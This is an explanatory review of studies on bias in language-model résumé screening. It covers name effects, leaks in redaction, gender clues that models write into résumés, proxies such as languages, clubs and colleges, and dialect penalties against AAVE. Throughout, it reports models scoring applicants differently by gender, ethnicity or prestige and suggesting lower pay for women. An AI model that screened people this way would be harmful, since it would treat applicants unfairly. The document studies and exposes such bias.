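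The wording of a job advertisement can affect which candidates a model favours. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), some models favoured non-White candidates when an advertisement used inclusive language, and some penalised them when it mentioned "cultural fit". Karvonen and Marks similarly found gaps that appeared only when prompts included realistic details about a company.

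A flaw in a test can also produce a gap where none exists. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions for part of the hiring test, Black-named applicants seemed to fall 0.32 points behind. But their schedule had accidentally put more of the Black names on weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the difference was 0.01 points.

An earlier study of charitable aid suggested that models favour minorities when they rate people one at a time but penalise some minority groups when they rank people side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested this in hiring, lending and emergency care and found no such reversal.

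Both explanations are probably partly right. The models in the audit by Gao and colleagues all answered the same question, so test design cannot explain why they differed. The before-and-after comparisons show that post-training is one cause of such differences, but it cannot explain why a single model favours different groups in different tests, unless the tests used different versions of the model. The evidence for a general change from favouring White names to favouring Black ones is weak, because it mostly comes from GPT-3.5, which has favoured White names in some tests and Black names in others.

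### What deleting the name would do

Deleting names could help minority applicants, hurt them or make almost no difference, depending on the model and the task.

| Screener and task | Names it favoured | What deleting names would do |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, yes or no | White and male | Remove a penalty of about 2 points for Black applicants and for women |
| Embedding models, ranking by similarity | Usually White, often male | Remove a penalty that varies widely between jobs |
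| Llama-3.1-8B, yes or no | Black | Remove an advantage of 3 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku, yes or no | Female | Remove an advantage of nearly 6 points |
| Rozado's 22 models, choosing between two CVs | Female | Remove a lead of 57 to 43 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, yes or no | Neither race nor gender, measurably | Change almost nothing on average |
| GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, scoring | No group, measurably | Change almost nothing on average |

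These experiments mostly compare one name with another, so they do not show how a model would treat an application with no name. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with and without names. Some models scored the same résumé lower when it had a name, whether a man's or a woman's, and others scored it higher. Deleting every name would apply this effect to all applicants. If the software that removes names misses a few, those applicants may gain or lose only because their names are still there.

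The average difference can also be zero even when names change individual decisions. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to the two profiles in 1,775 of 24,024 pairs, or about 7%, but it favoured the Black name almost exactly as often as the White one. Some of these differences may have been random, as the repeated runs by Ul Haq and colleagues suggest, but deleting names would prevent any that the names caused.

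Removing names from real applications may barely change the gaps between groups, even when a model responds to names. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns, colleges and other obvious clues from the 801 teaching applications and had GPT-3.5 assess them again. The differences in how often it gave high ratings to men and women, and to applicants of different races, changed little. This is to be expected if names have small effects. If a quarter of applicants get the top rating and a favoured name raises scores by a tenth of a standard deviation, giving all of them that name would raise the share with the top rating to only about 28%. Most of a much larger gap between groups would have to come from the rest of the application, whether from real differences in qualifications or from proxies.

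## Can a model still tell who the applicant is?

Some of the gaps that remained after the Texas teaching applications were redacted may come from proxies, but only if a model could still detect differences between redacted applications from different groups. The software may miss a name, or an applicant's identity may show in details and wording that the software was not meant to delete.

### Names that slip through

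The CV sorter on the Dutch academic jobs platform uses pattern matching to redact text with a predictable format, such as e-mail addresses. To redact names, it uses named entity recognition, which labels words as people, places or organisations.

Mohammadi and colleagues traced the sorter's trouble with middle initials to a small programming fault. The software builds up a name word by word, and an initial failed the test for whether the name was continuing, so it found no name in "Ada K. Lovelace". Fixing the fault raised the share of surnames removed from 92.3% to 96.6%, which would still leave about 10 surnames in a pile of 300 CVs. The count is strict, since a single surviving mention anywhere in a CV counted as a miss. But a language model wrote all the CVs to the same academic template, and real ones may be harder to clean.

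A name that redaction misses does harm only if the screener responds to it. To test whether it does, the researchers edited the CVs and scored them again with the same model.

| Change to each CV | Average change in score, out of 100 | CVs moving in or out of the top 75 |
|---|---|---|
| New phone number | 0.49 | 0 |
| Name replaced with a placeholder | 0.62 | 1 |
| New name, from one of four sets differing in perceived gender and ethnicity | 0.57 to 0.66 | 0 or 1 |
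| Institutions masked | 0.96 | 2 |

The phone number serves as a control because the sorter turns the whole text into a list of numbers, so any edit shifts the score a little. Changing a name shifted scores hardly more than changing a phone number, but masking institutions shifted them more. These institutions were invented, and real ones with established reputations would probably have a larger effect. The figures give the size of each shift but not its direction, so they don't show whether any group gained.

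### Clues that a model writes into a résumé

Many applicants now use a language model to write or improve their résumés. If the model is given the applicant's name, it may add clues about gender to the text before an employer deletes the name.

*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* tested this with 30 profiles from questionnaires that real users of a German job-matching service had filled in. The profiles listed skills and preferences but no names. The researchers paired each profile with the same 40 names, ten each for German men, German women, Turkish men and Turkish women. ChatGPT (GPT-4o-mini), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and several sizes of the open model Qwen 3 then wrote a résumé for every pair, or 1,200 per model. Because each profile appeared under every name, any consistent difference between the groups had to come from the names.

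The researchers deleted the section with personal details and every other mention of the applicant's name. Because German job titles often mark gender, they also changed *Beraterin* (female consultant) to *Berater* and merged pairs such as *Kaufmann* and *Kauffrau* (salesman and saleswoman) into a single form.

Then they trained a classifier to guess whether the model had written each résumé for a man or a woman. The classifier first gives every word in a résumé a weight, which is the number of times the word appears multiplied by

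log(number of résumés / number of résumés containing the word) + 1

A word that appears in all 1,200 résumés has a multiplier of 1, while a word that appears in only 12 has a multiplier of 5.6, so rare words count for more. The classifier multiplies each word's weight by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the résumé is a man's. Training sets the coefficients to best fit résumés for which the applicant's gender is known, and a penalty pushes the coefficients of unhelpful words to zero.

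The researchers repeated this 30 times, each time training on 80% of the résumés and testing on the rest. They kept all résumés from one profile in the same set, because otherwise the classifier might have learned quirks of particular profiles instead of general signs of gender.

| Model that wrote the résumés | Correct guesses of gender | AUC for gender | AUC for ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 82.5% | 0.900 | 0.499 |
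| Gemini | 87.7% | 0.915 | 0.540 |
| Qwen 3, 8B version | 67.0% | 0.754 | 0.503 |

The AUC is higher than the share of correct guesses because it measures how well the classifier ranks a man's résumé against a woman's, and comparing two résumés is easier than judging one alone.

The classifier that predicted gender from ChatGPT's résumés used about five words on average. The most predictive was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which ChatGPT tended to use for women. The gendered pair *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau* appeared mostly in men's résumés. Merging that pair didn't remove the clue, which was the choice between a gendered word and a neutral one. Based on the average coefficient, an otherwise typical résumé that used *Fachkraft* one standard deviation more than average had about a 27% chance of being a man's. Gemini also used *Fachkraft* for women, but preferred *Profi*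 ("professional") for men.

Employers could easily add *Fachkraft* to the list of words that their software merges, but it is hard to know that it belongs there, because a careful writer of German would choose it to avoid revealing gender. With another model or language, different words would give away gender. The researchers recommend that employers look for such words and neutralise them, and that applicants leave their names out of the prompt.

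The near-chance results for ethnicity may not carry over to real applications. The German and Turkish names came with identical profiles, so the experiment measured only the ethnic clues that the models added. The models added few, though they occasionally listed Turkish as the applicant's mother tongue. Real applicants of Turkish descent may list the language themselves, or mention a school or club that suggests their ethnicity.

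Text written by a model can also reveal what the model was told, in ways researchers may overlook. When Mohammadi and colleagues had a model write CVs for candidates at four levels of quality, it wrote longer ones for stronger candidates. Sorting by length alone put all 75 of the best candidates at the top. The researchers had checked the CVs for repetitive wording, but that check could not detect differences in length.

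They then generated a new set of CVs with a common word limit. Length became a much weaker guide to quality, but the correlation between quality and the number of times a CV mentioned the publication venues named in the advertisement rose from 0.77 to 0.93. A different model wrote the second set, which may account for part of the change. Still, the word limit did not make the quality levels harder to tell apart.

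### A larger test in English

*Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November 2026, found that gender also leaks into English résumés written by newer models. According to a Russian news report, *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026), the researchers had six models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, write 35,280 résumés for 98 American occupations, or 60 per model and occupation. They varied only the applicant's gender. After they removed names, pronouns and other direct references, a classifier still guessed the gender correctly 81% of the time.

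The women's résumés more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. The German researchers looked for a similar pattern using lists of assertive and caring words and found no consistent difference. The results may differ because of how much information the models received. In the PNAS study, the wording became less stereotyped when the models had details of the applicant's education and experience, and the German profiles were detailed, with about 95 answers each.

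The researchers also asked the models to score the résumés. Women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold no more than 10% of jobs, and higher by about the same amount where women hold more than 80%. In a simulated screening round, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to get through.

Across all occupations, these differences almost cancelled out. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School suggests that this explains why earlier studies contradicted one another, since a model can look fair on average without being fair in any single occupation. The same cancelling could also explain the near-zero average effects of names in other recent audits. Rozado's experiment fits this explanation only partly, because every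 model in it favoured women overall.

The gaps in scores had two sources. Models scored the same résumé differently when the researchers changed the stated gender, and the wording the models had used for men and women also affected the scores. Hiding the stated gender from the screener removes only the first source, as with the recommendation letters in the experiment by Bohren and colleagues.

When told the applicant's gender, the models also recommended 1.6% less pay for women on average, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. In occupations with very large pay gaps, the difference could reach about $186. When a name signalled gender instead, five of the six models still suggested less for women in those occupations, while GPT 5.4 suggested more. Telling the models to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing, and telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%.

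*Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the project, reported that models discriminated against women, and did so more when they both wrote and screened the applications. The 2026 version still finds both effects in male-dominated occupations but almost no average gap in scores. Newer models may explain the difference.

Models can change the substance of a résumé as well as its wording. Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT wrote almost 17,300 résumés for women and as many for men, covering 54 occupations. It made the women younger and less experienced than the men, then gave the women's résumés lower scores. Redaction software wouldn't delete an applicant's experience, because the employer needs to know about it. Applicants can prevent much of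 this harm by supplying their own work history and checking the résumé the model writes.

### Text that people write themselves

The 81% figure comes from résumés that models wrote for imaginary people. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) points out that it does not show how accurately an employer could identify real applicants' gender.

Parasurama and Sedoc (2022) come closer to that question in *Gendered Language in Resumes and Its Implications for Algorithmic Bias in Hiring*. They trained classifiers on about 709,000 real résumés from IT firms and tried to hide gender by removing identifiers, hobbies and other clues. A lot of information about gender remained. A classifier based on weighted word counts, like the German one, reached an AUC of 0.75, and more advanced language-processing models reached about 0.80. Much of what predicted gender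 had little to do with words people think of as masculine or feminine.

Real résumés thus seem to reveal less about gender than the ones ChatGPT wrote in German, even though real men and women also differ in their careers and interests. This may be because a model that tends to use *Fachkraft* for women will do so consistently, whereas human writers each have their own habits. The comparison is rough, because the languages, occupations and methods of redaction all differed. But if it holds, AI-written résumés could make men and women easier to tell apart when applicants tell the model their gender, and could make everyone sound more alike when they don't.

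Reading a redacted document is a poor way to check whether it still reveals someone's demographic group. In *Write It Like You See It* (Adam and colleagues, 2022), researchers removed explicit references to race from clinical notes. Models could still identify Black patients from the redacted notes, but physicians could not. In a simulation, models trained on these notes could also reproduce existing racial bias in treatment decisions. A recruiter who sees no sign of race in redacted résumés may likewise be missing patterns that software can find.

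All these classifiers learned from labelled examples, but a language model can often guess personal details without such training. For *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave models comments by real Reddit users and asked for details such as the writers' location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one of the paper's examples, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", an unusual traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, so the comment reveals the writer's city without naming it. Résumés are less chatty than Reddit comments, but they are full of places, institutions and dates, and today's models are much more capable than those of 2023.

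The reliability of a guess also depends on the mix of applicants. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, 100 of them women, and a classifier correctly identifies 81% of the women and 81% of the men. It will label 252 résumés as women's, but 171 of those will belong to men. A screener that marked down every résumé labelled as a woman's would penalise about twice as many men as women. But each woman would be over four times as likely as each man to be penalised, so women as a group would still be worse off.

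### From a good guess to an unfair decision

A trained classifier can show that a clue is present in the text, but not that the screening model notices it. The German classifier was trained on 960 labelled résumés in each round, which let it learn that *Fachkraft* pointed to a woman. Employers don't give a screening model such labelled examples, though it may have learned the association during its original training. A more direct test is to ask the screening model to guess the applicant's background. The experiment with AAVE prompts showed that models differ in this ability.

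How accurately gender can be guessed from redacted applications limits how much pass rates can differ between men and women, because a screener's decisions can themselves be used as guesses. Suppose that equal numbers of men and women apply, and that 60% of the men and 50% of the women pass. Someone who guessed "man" for every pass and "woman" for every fail would be right 55% of the time. In general, the accuracy of such guesses is 50% plus half the gap in pass rates. If no method could correctly guess gender from the redacted text more than 52% of the time, the gap could not exceed 4 percentage points.

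This reasoning is less reassuring about ethnicity than the German results might suggest, because it requires the best possible guesser. Counting words is a simple method, and a stronger one might find ethnic clues that it missed. The limit is also very loose, so accurate guessing doesn't imply a large gap. If 81% were the best possible accuracy, the gap could be anywhere from 0 to 62 points. In the PNAS study's simulated screening of male-dominated occupations, the gap was 4.8 points.

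*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* describes leakage of identity clues as a prerequisite for bias, not direct evidence of discrimination. Whether a clue affects decisions depends on the screening system and how the employer uses it.

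## Do the remaining clues change decisions?

In two 2026 experiments, researchers added clubs, hobbies and other background details to résumés without names, then asked language models to judge them. In Singapore, Tan and colleagues found that models consistently preferred details associated with some ethnic groups to those associated with others. In Australia, Chen and Xiao found almost no difference in scores. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the Singapore experiment mainly measured how often one group scored higher, and the score differences were small.

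### Singapore: a consistent order of preference

Tan and colleagues collected 100 real job advertisements and had a language model write a résumé for each, with slightly too little experience and one missing skill so that scores could rise or fall. They then added a section on languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. One version for a Malay man listed English and Malay, the martial art silat, crowd control at Friday prayers, and gym workouts. One for a Chinese woman listed English and Mandarin, the Girl Guides, befriending people at an elderly day-care centre, and baking.

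The researchers wrote five such lists for men and five for women in each of four groups: Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian. They added each list to each of the 100 original résumés, which had no such section. Including the originals, this made 4,100 résumés.

The researchers first checked whether models could guess applicants' ethnicity and gender, using F1, a measure that counts both wrong labels and missed cases. Suppose a model labels ten résumés as Malay and is right about eight, but there are 16 Malay résumés in all. Its precision is 80%, its recall is 50%, and its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.62. The models' F1 scores, averaged over the groups, ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender.

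The researchers then removed one kind of detail at a time. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Flash.

| Details left on the résumé | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for gender |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | about 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.861 |
| Languages and activities | about 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages only | about 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.474 |
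| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |

The model could infer ethnicity from languages alone, but could infer gender only from several weaker clues combined. The table does not show that deleting languages would hide ethnicity, because languages were always removed last. The model was never given a résumé that mentioned silat and Friday prayers but not Malay. Chen and Xiao noticed this gap and designed their own experiment to fill it.

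To see whether the details affected decisions, Tan and colleagues gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two tasks. In the first, a model compared each résumé containing added details with its original and either chose one or declared a tie. The win rate is the average score of the résumés with added details, counting a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A model that ignored those details would give every group a win rate of 0.5. Across all jobs, the average win rates were 0.63 for Chinese applicants, 0.60 for Caucasian, 0.59 for Malay and 0.58 for Indian applicants.

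All four groups beat the originals, so models favored the extra section regardless of which group it described. The groups differed much less from one another. A gap of 0.05 between Chinese and Indian applicants equals turning five losses in every 100 comparisons into wins. Within a single model, the best and worst of the eight groups were 0.065 apart on average.

In the second task, models scored each résumé separately from 1 to 100. A group's top-score rate is the share of jobs for which one of its résumés got the highest score, including ties. A group that got the highest score for two of four jobs and missed it by one point for the other two would have a rate of 50%. If the added details made no difference, every group's rate would be 100%. The average rate was about 30%, and the highest and lowest group rates were 6.3 percentage points apart.

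Chinese men had the best average rank in both tasks. Indian applicants did worst in the comparisons, and Malay women did worst in the scoring. Different models put the groups in similar orders, with agreement between 0.42 and 0.73 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Random variation in scores would not produce such similar orders across so many models.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether models would be fairer if they had to give two or three sentences of reasons before answering. The average gap grew slightly, from 0.065 to 0.072 in win rates and from 6.3 to 7.2 points in top-score rates. But about as many models had a smaller gap as had a larger one, so asking for reasons had no reliable effect.

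### Australia: recognisable backgrounds, nearly equal scores

Chen and Xiao wrote 20 résumés for four professional occupations in Sydney and made 31 versions of each. One version had no clues to ethnicity. The others suggested that the applicant was Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese, with clues that ranged from explicit to subtle. Every version listed English as the only language, so the only clues were in sentences about community work, activities and interests.

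Nine models with publicly downloadable weights then guessed each applicant's background. Overall, they named the intended group for 75.7% of these résumés, a share called the recovery rate. Every model identified every applicant's group from explicit clues, but with subtle clues the recovery rate ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across models. Deleting the list of languages therefore does not hide ethnicity if the remaining clues are clear enough.

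Recognising an applicant's background hardly affected the score. Any penalty shared by the four minority groups was smaller than 0.13 points out of 100. With whole-number scores, that is like one résumé in eight losing a single point. Even if the whole effect came from the third of résumés with explicit clues, those résumés would lose less than 0.4 points on average. These limits apply only to an effect that all four groups share, because a bonus for one group could partly cancel a penalty for another.

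The yes-or-no decisions revealed less. Most models shortlisted every applicant, which left no differences to measure.

### What a forced choice measures

The only large disparity in the Australian experiment, a selection ratio of 0.39, disappeared once models could declare ties. A model produces that ratio if it picks the minority applicant in 28 of 100 pairs and the Anglo applicant in the other 72.

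Chen and Xiao attribute the 0.39 to the design of the test. Models that had to choose usually picked the first résumé. They also chose the version with an extra section 64.8% of the time when that section gave no clue to ethnicity, and between 58.8% and 63.4% when it did.

Position alone cannot favour a group if researchers try both orders, because a model that always picks the first résumé will pick each applicant once. So unless one group came first more often, something other than position must have shifted the choices towards Anglo applicants. Even a slight preference would have been enough, as in Rozado's experiment.

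Chen and Xiao go too far in calling the ratio "spurious". A forced choice exaggerates the size of a preference, but an employer who needs a strict ranking also has to break ties, and breaking them against the same group every time would harm that group. Castleman and colleagues point out that many real screening systems do not let the model abstain.

Tied ratings can also hide a preference. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models review 252 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, changing only the details about the author. One model, Ministral 8B, gave accepted papers the same final rating in 94% of comparisons between a highly ranked university and a lower-ranked one. The researchers then looked at the probabilities the model assigned to each possible rating. For example, if it puts 60% on a 6 and 40% on a 7, its final rating is 6 but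 its expected rating is 6.4. If another university's name changes the split to 55% and 45%, the final rating is still 6 but the expected rating rises to 6.45.

The highly ranked university had the higher expected rating in 68.6% of comparisons, and the lower-ranked one did in 26.6%. These figures also don't show how large the differences were, since a difference of 0.01 counted as a win. But they show that a model can return ties almost every time and still consistently favor one side. The models in the Australian experiment were open-weight, so researchers could check them the same way.

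### Why the two experiments differ

Forced choice does not explain the Singapore results, because Tan and colleagues let their models declare ties. The experiments differed in several other ways.

| | Singapore | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Different for each ethnic group | English only, for everyone |
| Other clues | Stereotypical activities, volunteering and hobbies, all at once | Prose ranging from explicit to subtle |
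| Candidates | Slightly underqualified | Met every essential requirement |
| Models | 18, both commercial and open-weight | Nine open-weight |
| Main measures | Win rates and top-score rates | Selection ratios and scores |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the choice of measure. In Singapore, most groups' average scores were within 2% of the model's overall average, or about 1.4 points on a score of 70. This is larger than the Australian limit of 0.13 points but still small. The top-score rate makes the differences look bigger because a résumé that misses the highest score by one point counts the same as one that misses by 30.

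Such small differences can still affect applicants when many of them have similar scores. When Ul Haq and colleagues scored the same CVs repeatedly with GPT-6.1 Sol, a typical CV's score varied by 1.4 points, enough to move it about two places in a pool of 41 to 65. Random variation may help an applicant in one application and hurt them in the next, but a group penalty of the same size would hurt the same people every time.

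The strength of the candidates probably matters too, because a preference is more likely to change a decision when the candidate is borderline. The Australian applicants were good enough that most models accepted all of them, while the Singapore applicants had weaknesses that a model could overlook or penalize.

The choice of models is a weaker explanation. Both experiments included Qwen3-14B, which had one of the smaller gaps in Singapore, so its results fit both findings. But Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model of about the size Chen and Xiao used, had the largest gap in Singapore. Tan and colleagues found no clear link between the gap and a model's size or developer.

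Languages made a large difference to at least one model. In a further test, Tan and colleagues added only a line about languages to the originals for 98 jobs and had four models compare the new versions with the originals. All four favoured the Chinese version most. With GPT-5-mini, its win rate against the original was 0.89, which was 0.133 higher than the rate for the least favoured group. With Mistral Small 3.2, the gap was only 0.008. The Australian experiment could not have found such an effect, because every applicant listed the same language.

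### Is a club or a language irrelevant to the job?

Tan and colleagues treat any difference between the groups as unfair because none of the added details was a job requirement. But an employer can reasonably value something an advertisement does not require. About three-quarters of Singapore's population is Chinese, so Mandarin could help an account manager or a waiter. A preference for Mandarin speakers could then reflect a useful skill, a bias in favour of Chinese applicants, or both.

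The activities also differed in more than the ethnicity they suggested. Seven of the ten lists for Chinese applicants include a position of responsibility, such as team captain or club president, compared with three of the Caucasian lists, one Indian list and none of the Malay ones. Employers often look for leadership, and the models may have rewarded these positions instead of ethnicity. Ranking the groups by how many lists include such a position closely matches their order by win rate, in which Chinese applicants came first, Caucasian applicants second, and Malay and Indian applicants last.

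Testing more models or more jobs would not solve this problem, because the same 40 lists appeared every time. A better test would give every group the same positions. Comparing the lists within each group would also help, since two lists for Malay men should get similar results if ethnicity is what matters. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) uses a similar check for names, replacing one White woman's name with another's to see how much the results change.

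Tan and colleagues argue that relevance to the job is unlikely to explain everything, because Chinese applicants came first in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed jobs. The language test supports their argument because it included no activities. But the type of job did matter for Chinese men, who ranked highest in 15 of the 18 models for mixed jobs and in only four for female-dominated jobs, such as nursing and preschool teaching. The models may have treated a robotics club as less relevant to nursing, or they may have reproduced a stereotype about male nurses.

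What a person writes about can be even harder to separate from their qualifications. A researcher's topic is the substance of their work, but it can also identify them. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the authors' names from ten scientific papers. GPT-4o-mini still named the real authors for six of them, probably because its training data included earlier versions of the papers or news about them. Few job applicants are that well known, but a journalist who writes mainly about one immigrant community may reveal their own background through the articles that qualify them for the job.

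### Separating fair influences from unfair ones

Causal methods try to measure how much of a gap comes through each kind of detail. For *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) built 60,884 résumés for five occupations from American population statistics, so that education, experience, names and places varied together roughly as they do among real workers. They sorted these details according to American discrimination law, which can allow a disparity that comes from genuine job requirements. They counted education and years of experience as legitimate, and names and home states as illegitimate proxies.

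An invented example shows how the method splits a 5-point gap between men and women. The table gives the average score for each combination of qualifications and proxies, with everything else unchanged.

| | Proxies typical of men | Proxies typical of women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications typical of men | 75 | 73 |
| Qualifications typical of women | 71 | 70 |

Changing the qualifications lowers the score by 4 points with men's proxies and by 3 with women's, so the method attributes the average, 3.5 points, to qualifications. Changing the proxies lowers the score by 2 points or 1, depending on the qualifications, so the method attributes 1.5 points to proxies. Together these make up the full 5 points, but an employer who saw only that total would not know that most of it came from qualifications.

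Effects from qualifications and proxies usually appeared together. Yu and colleagues ran 120 tests covering gender and race, with different occupations, models and résumé formats. Qualifications and proxies both had significant effects in 53 tests. In six tests the gap came only from qualifications, and in another six only from proxies. In six more, opposing effects cancelled out, so the total gap was close to zero even though the model treated the groups differently.

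The method also measures a "direct" effect of gender or race, which does not pass through any of the listed details. Yu and colleagues found this effect in 49 of the 80 tests without photographs. A model that sees only a résumé must infer the applicant's gender from it, so "direct" here probably means that the effect came through details the analysis did not fully capture. For example, the researchers grouped rare categories together, which may have obscured some of the information in names.

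Deciding which résumé details are legitimate and which are proxies is a value judgement, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. Even years of experience can reflect earlier discrimination, as Bohren and colleagues show in their work on systemic discrimination. *PopResume* avoids the harder cases because its only proxies are names and states. Someone using the method on the Singapore résumés would first have to decide whether Mandarin is a skill or a proxy, and the answer could reasonably differ between a sales job and a laboratory job.

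Castleman and colleagues found some evidence that models take the job into account. They gave models pairs of equally qualified applicants who differed in race or gender. Most disparities favoured women and Black applicants, but they were smaller or reversed for a sales job that required German.

### Awards, colleges and prestige

In the same experiment, Castleman and colleagues compared names with awards and organisational roles that revealed an applicant's group, such as a prize from an association for professionals of one race or gender. Software that deletes only names and contact details would leave these awards and roles in. The nine models were allowed to decline to choose between equal candidates. They generally chose more often when an award or role revealed the group than when a name did.

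With these awards and roles, models picked White men over an equally qualified applicant from another group in 14% of cases, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups. This is the opposite of the Singapore result, where minority applicants lost out. The markers may explain part of the result, because awards for Black or female professionals are common, while an award reserved for White men would look strange to most readers, and models may respond to it similarly.

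Colleges are a more ordinary proxy that redaction often leaves in. In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) changed the names and colleges on real résumés and had 12 models score how well each résumé matched a job, from 1 to 10. The colleges were Ivy League universities, historically Black colleges, women's colleges and lesser-known ones. The researchers concluded that newer models had mostly stopped responding to race and gender but still responded to colleges. In Llama 3.1, the college affected scores in 40% of occupations, up from 20% in the previous version.

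However, the effects were tiny. Averaged over groups of occupations, Llama 3.1's scores for graduates of Black or women's colleges differed from its scores for Ivy League graduates by no more than about 0.03 points out of 10. For GPT-4o, the difference was at most 0.01 points. The true effects may be somewhat larger, because the statistical method shrinks estimates towards zero and effects in different occupations could cancel out. The 40% figure measures only how many occupations showed an effect, not how large it was.

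These comparisons also mix race or gender with prestige. An employer who prefers Harvard to a historically Black college may be responding to Harvard's reputation. Karvonen and Marks tried to reduce this problem by comparing colleges of more similar standing.

Experiments on peer review isolate prestige better, because the paper stays the same while the university changes. All nine models tested by Macharla Vasu and colleagues favoured highly ranked universities. The effect was sometimes large enough to change a decision. When papers that the conference had rejected were attributed to a highly ranked university, QwQ-32B accepted 21.4% of them, compared with 17.5% when they were attributed to a lower-ranked one. Gender had smaller effects, which differed between models.

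Howell and colleagues found a weaker preference in GPT-4o-mini. They attributed the same papers to authors at Harvard or Stanford, or at a less prestigious public university in the same state. Attributing papers to the less prestigious universities lowered quality scores by 1% or less and raised the share of recommendations to reject from 6.7% to 7.2%. But the papers were already published and most were far from rejection, so the effect on borderline papers could be larger.

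Developers have trained models to avoid racial and gender discrimination, but probably not to ignore prestige. This may be why models favor prestigious universities more consistently than they favor a particular race or gender. If so, hiding names would do little to reduce this preference. Prestige can also stand in for social class, and for race where some groups have less access to elite universities.

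### Does hiding the name make these clues count for more?

No published study of language models appears to have both hidden the name and varied a proxy on the same résumés, so whether hiding names moves bias to proxies in these models is untested. Iso and colleagues varied both names and colleges, but every résumé had a name.

Two experiments partly address this question. Howell and colleagues found that listing a less prestigious university raised the rate of recommendations to reject by 1.6 percentage points more for women than for men. So the weight a model gives to a proxy can depend on the name beside it. But their condition without names also removed the university, so it cannot show how much prestige would count when the author's name is hidden.

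In some of their hiring decisions, Wang and colleagues hid the candidate's work experience. Among models that had been through post-training, grades counted for nearly twice as much as a result, and education also counted for more. A stated disability hurt candidates more than before, while women's advantage shrank and the effect of race did not clearly change. Language models can therefore shift weight to other details when one is missing. But hiding a name may not cause the same shift, because it removes almost no information about a candidate's ability, whereas hiding work experience removes a great deal.

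The missing experiment would not be hard to run, because Tan and colleagues have released their résumés. Other researchers could add Chinese, Malay, Indian and Western names to copies, then compare how much listing Mandarin or silat changes a score with and without a matching name.

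## Dialect as a proxy

Removing an applicant's name does not remove a dialect such as AAVE from what they write or say. This hardly matters for a résumé made up of job titles and dates, but employers may also ask for a cover letter, typed answers or a recorded interview, all of which a language model can read. The teaching applications from Texas, for example, included interview transcripts.

In most experiments, models judge the writer of a text in AAVE more harshly than the writer of the same text in Standard American English. The penalty is often much larger than the effect of a name. But the texts are mostly either tweets or short passages that researchers wrote, so it is unclear how much of the penalty real applicants face.

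### The matched-guise method

Linguists measure attitudes to dialects with the matched-guise test, which Lambert and colleagues developed in 1960. Listeners hear the same passage in two accents or languages and describe each speaker. Since the content is the same, any difference in the descriptions reflects the listeners' attitudes to the accent or language.

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the test to language models. It used 2,019 tweets in AAVE, each with a translation into Standard American English. In a tweet about waking from bad dreams, for example, "I be so happy" becomes "I am so happy", and "they be feelin too real" becomes "they feel too real".

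Linguists call the *be* in both places habitual *be*. It marks something that happens regularly, so the writer is happy after every bad dream, not just today. The spelling *feelin* reflects a common pronunciation of words ending in *-ing*. Neither feature indicates whether the writer could do a job.

The researchers put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded how likely the model was to continue with each of a list of adjectives. The association between an adjective and AAVE is the average, over all pairs, of

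log(probability after the AAVE text / probability after the standard text)

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after an AAVE text and 1% after its Standard American English translation, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69, to the average. A positive average means the model links the adjective more strongly with AAVE than with Standard American English, and a negative average means the opposite.

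Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and compared the results with surveys in which Americans chose adjectives for ethnic groups. The adjectives that the models linked most strongly with African American Vernacular English were more negative than the ones survey respondents chose for African Americans in any year, even in the earliest survey, from 1933. But when the researchers named the race in the prompt instead of using the dialect, the top adjectives from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive.

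The models also linked speakers of AAVE less strongly with jobs, especially jobs that require a degree, such as professor or economist. Cook, soldier and guard were among the jobs they linked most strongly with AAVE. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used AAVE and 62.1% of those who used Standard American English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life in prison for 27.7% of defendants who used AAVE and 22.8% of those who used Standard American English.

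A general bias against non-standard English does not explain these results well. The researchers ran similar tests with Appalachian English and with texts containing random errors, and neither could account for the stereotypes. However, the newest model they tested dates from 2023, and none of the texts was a job application.

### Names and dialect in the same models

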